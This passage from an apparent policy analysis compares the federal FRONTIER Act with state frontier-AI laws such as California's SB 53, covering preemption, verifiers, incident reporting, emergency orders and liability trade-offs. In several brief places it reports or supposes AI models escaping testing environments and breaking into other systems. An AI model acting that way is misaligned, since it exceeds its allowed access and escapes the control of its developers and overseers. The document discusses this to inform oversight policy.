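| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
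| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

The spending test would cover young companies that have lighter duties under SB 53. A developer that has spent $1.5 billion on AI but earned only $60 million over three years would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor. But a developer earning $600 million a year would not have those duties if it had spent only $800 million on AI in three years, even though SB 53 covers it fully.

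The bill would also fix the clearest gap in SB 53's incident rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any loss of control of a frontier model, or any unauthorized access to its weights, as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. A developer whose model escaped a test and broke into another company would have to tell the federal government. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, as saying that a model had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

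Fines would be much larger because they would grow with time. A large developer that violated its framework and took 60 days to fix the violation could owe up to $60 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

**Judging adequacy.** Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier, which would have access to their unredacted records at any time. The verifier could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company did not make. That risk would give verifiers a reason to be strict even though the companies hire them.

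The verifier would have to decide whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a real safety standard, but it may be an easy one to meet. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is:

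$1 trillion × 0.001 = $1 billion

The model's benefits are 20 times its expected losses, so it passes under the federal definition. Now suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the risk, preventing $500 million in expected losses. Under a duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, a court would probably expect the developer to install it. Read literally, the federal definition would not require the safeguard, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Federal regulations could demand more, but companies would have a good argument against them based on the definition.

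If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order restricting the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

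This power resembles the release ban that Hochul removed from New York's bill, but it is broader in one way because it also covers models still in training. Its use would depend on the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, choosing to act, whereas New York's version would have let a state attorney general enforce the ban in court.

### How the bill could raise the standard and cap it

In the toy bargaining example, where strictness runs from 0 to 10, SB 53 is about a 3 and the FRONTIER Act might be a 6. Passing the FRONTIER Act would improve protection nationwide, including in the 47 states without a frontier AI law, but states could no longer set stricter rules of their own on the subjects it covers. For example, Illinois could not make its auditors judge adequacy at smaller companies, and New York's new office could not require additional disclosures.

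The bill leaves some room for the federal standard to become stricter without another act of Congress. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would then have to review them every year. A determined official could use this power to demand specific tests and safeguards, but one who disliked regulation could leave the minimum very low, and states would have no way to compensate.

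Coverage is less flexible, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them. A developer that built a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, would have no duties under the bill. States could not impose their own catastrophic-risk rules on that developer, because the bill preempts such rules for all AI developers, including those too small for the federal rules.

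Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations," so California might argue that duties it has enforced since January 2026 are not new. That argument would probably go to court.

The clause also leaves some stronger laws alone. It covers disclosure, outside assessment, incident reports and any requirement to get outside approval before a release. It does not mention an outright ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, or liability for the harm they cause. On this reading, states would lose the kinds of rule their governors had accepted but could still adopt the kinds that Newsom and Hochul had rejected. Companies would no doubt argue that a state release ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and a court might agree.

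The bill would also limit federal power. Emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order based on some other concern, such as foreign espionage, might still be possible.

### Who supports it, and can it pass?

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had worried about the June draft's effect on state laws. It now backs the FRONTIER Act because its narrower clause leaves states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. The bill would greatly expand AVERI's field, but Purser had criticized the June draft, so the support was not automatic.

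Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for still preempting states and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. State law might partly fill the whistleblower gap. The preemption clause covers disclosures by developers, not their employees, so SB 53's protection for staff who report catastrophic dangers would probably survive.

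The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had reached no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

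They would be doing so in a different Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. In late November, the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for a single national rulebook, after technology companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

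A Democratic Congress has little reason to pass the light national law that the White House wanted, and Trump has little reason to sign a federal minimum that lets states require more. A deal would therefore probably resemble the FRONTIER Act and trade stronger federal duties for limited preemption. If the two sides cannot agree, states can keep experimenting. Either way, a permanent federal limit at the level of SB 53 looks less likely than it did at the start of 2026.

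Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, called it "only the first step." But Congress may not find time to go further, and the states would meanwhile have lost some of their power to do so.

### Trading disclosure for protection from lawsuits

Even if states keep their powers, giving companies immunity in exchange for disclosure could weaken protection. Two recent state bills proposed such an exchange.

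| | SB 813, California, as of April 2025 | SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to do | Get its AI certified by an approved private body | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report |
| What it would have received | Immunity from civil liability for harm caused by the certified AI | No liability for critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly |
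| Main backer | Senator Jerry McNerney, its author | OpenAI, until it disowned the liability shield |
| What happened | McNerney's bill became law in 2026 without the immunity | Illinois passed SB 315 instead, which leaves liability alone |

SB 3444 was the worse bargain for the public because it would have let developers earn protection from some negligence suits by publishing documents whose contents they largely chose. Suppose a developer carelessly skips one of its usual tests, and a criminal then uses its model to cause a $1 billion blackout. Under ordinary law, the victims could sue for negligence, though they would have to prove that the test would have made a difference. Under SB 3444, they would also have had to show that the developer acted recklessly, meaning roughly that it knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

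SB 813 at least required an outside body to approve the system. There is a reasonable case for that exchange, since companies might submit to demanding inspections in return for some legal certainty. But a company seeking immunity would look for the most lenient approved body, and a body that relied on fees would have a reason to be lenient.

Companies have asked for legal protection in return for disclosure, but by December 2026 none of the enacted frontier laws had granted it. The federal proposals would not grant it either. The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, including negligence suits, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The FRONTIER Act also preserves state laws that apply to everyone, not just AI developers.

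### Should governments stop at disclosure for now?

Some people want governments to require only disclosure for now. Their main reason, which Anthropic gave in 2025, is that testing methods change too fast for rigid standards. CSIS adds that governments can quickly adopt rules that already have wide support. It compared nine state bills, international agreements and industry proposals, and found that all of them call for developers to assess and reduce risks, and to write and publish a safety framework. CSIS thinks these shared rules could serve as a blueprint for a federal law.

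The case for delaying safety standards until there is more evidence depends on officials noticing if disclosure fails. They are unlikely to notice in time if companies can keep a model's escape secret because nobody was injured, or replace a specific promise with a vague one without clearly disclosing the change. Anyone who favors delay therefore has a strong reason to support wider incident reporting and outside checks now.

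Others doubt that governments can usefully regulate AI development at all. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) distinguishes the use of AI within a country, which governments already regulate, from the global race to develop more capable models. He argues that the structure of that race weakens traditional regulation. A state cannot control what a Chinese laboratory does, and a strict enough rule might push some development elsewhere.

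Like Lehane's point about Chinese competitors, this is a better argument against licensing or a release ban than against disclosure. A report on how a model escaped is useful to Americans even if foreign companies never publish one. The objection becomes stronger as rules move from paperwork towards orders to halt development, such as those in the FRONTIER Act. Even then, a government that believes a particular model is about to cause a catastrophe would have good reason to stop it, whatever foreign competitors are doing.
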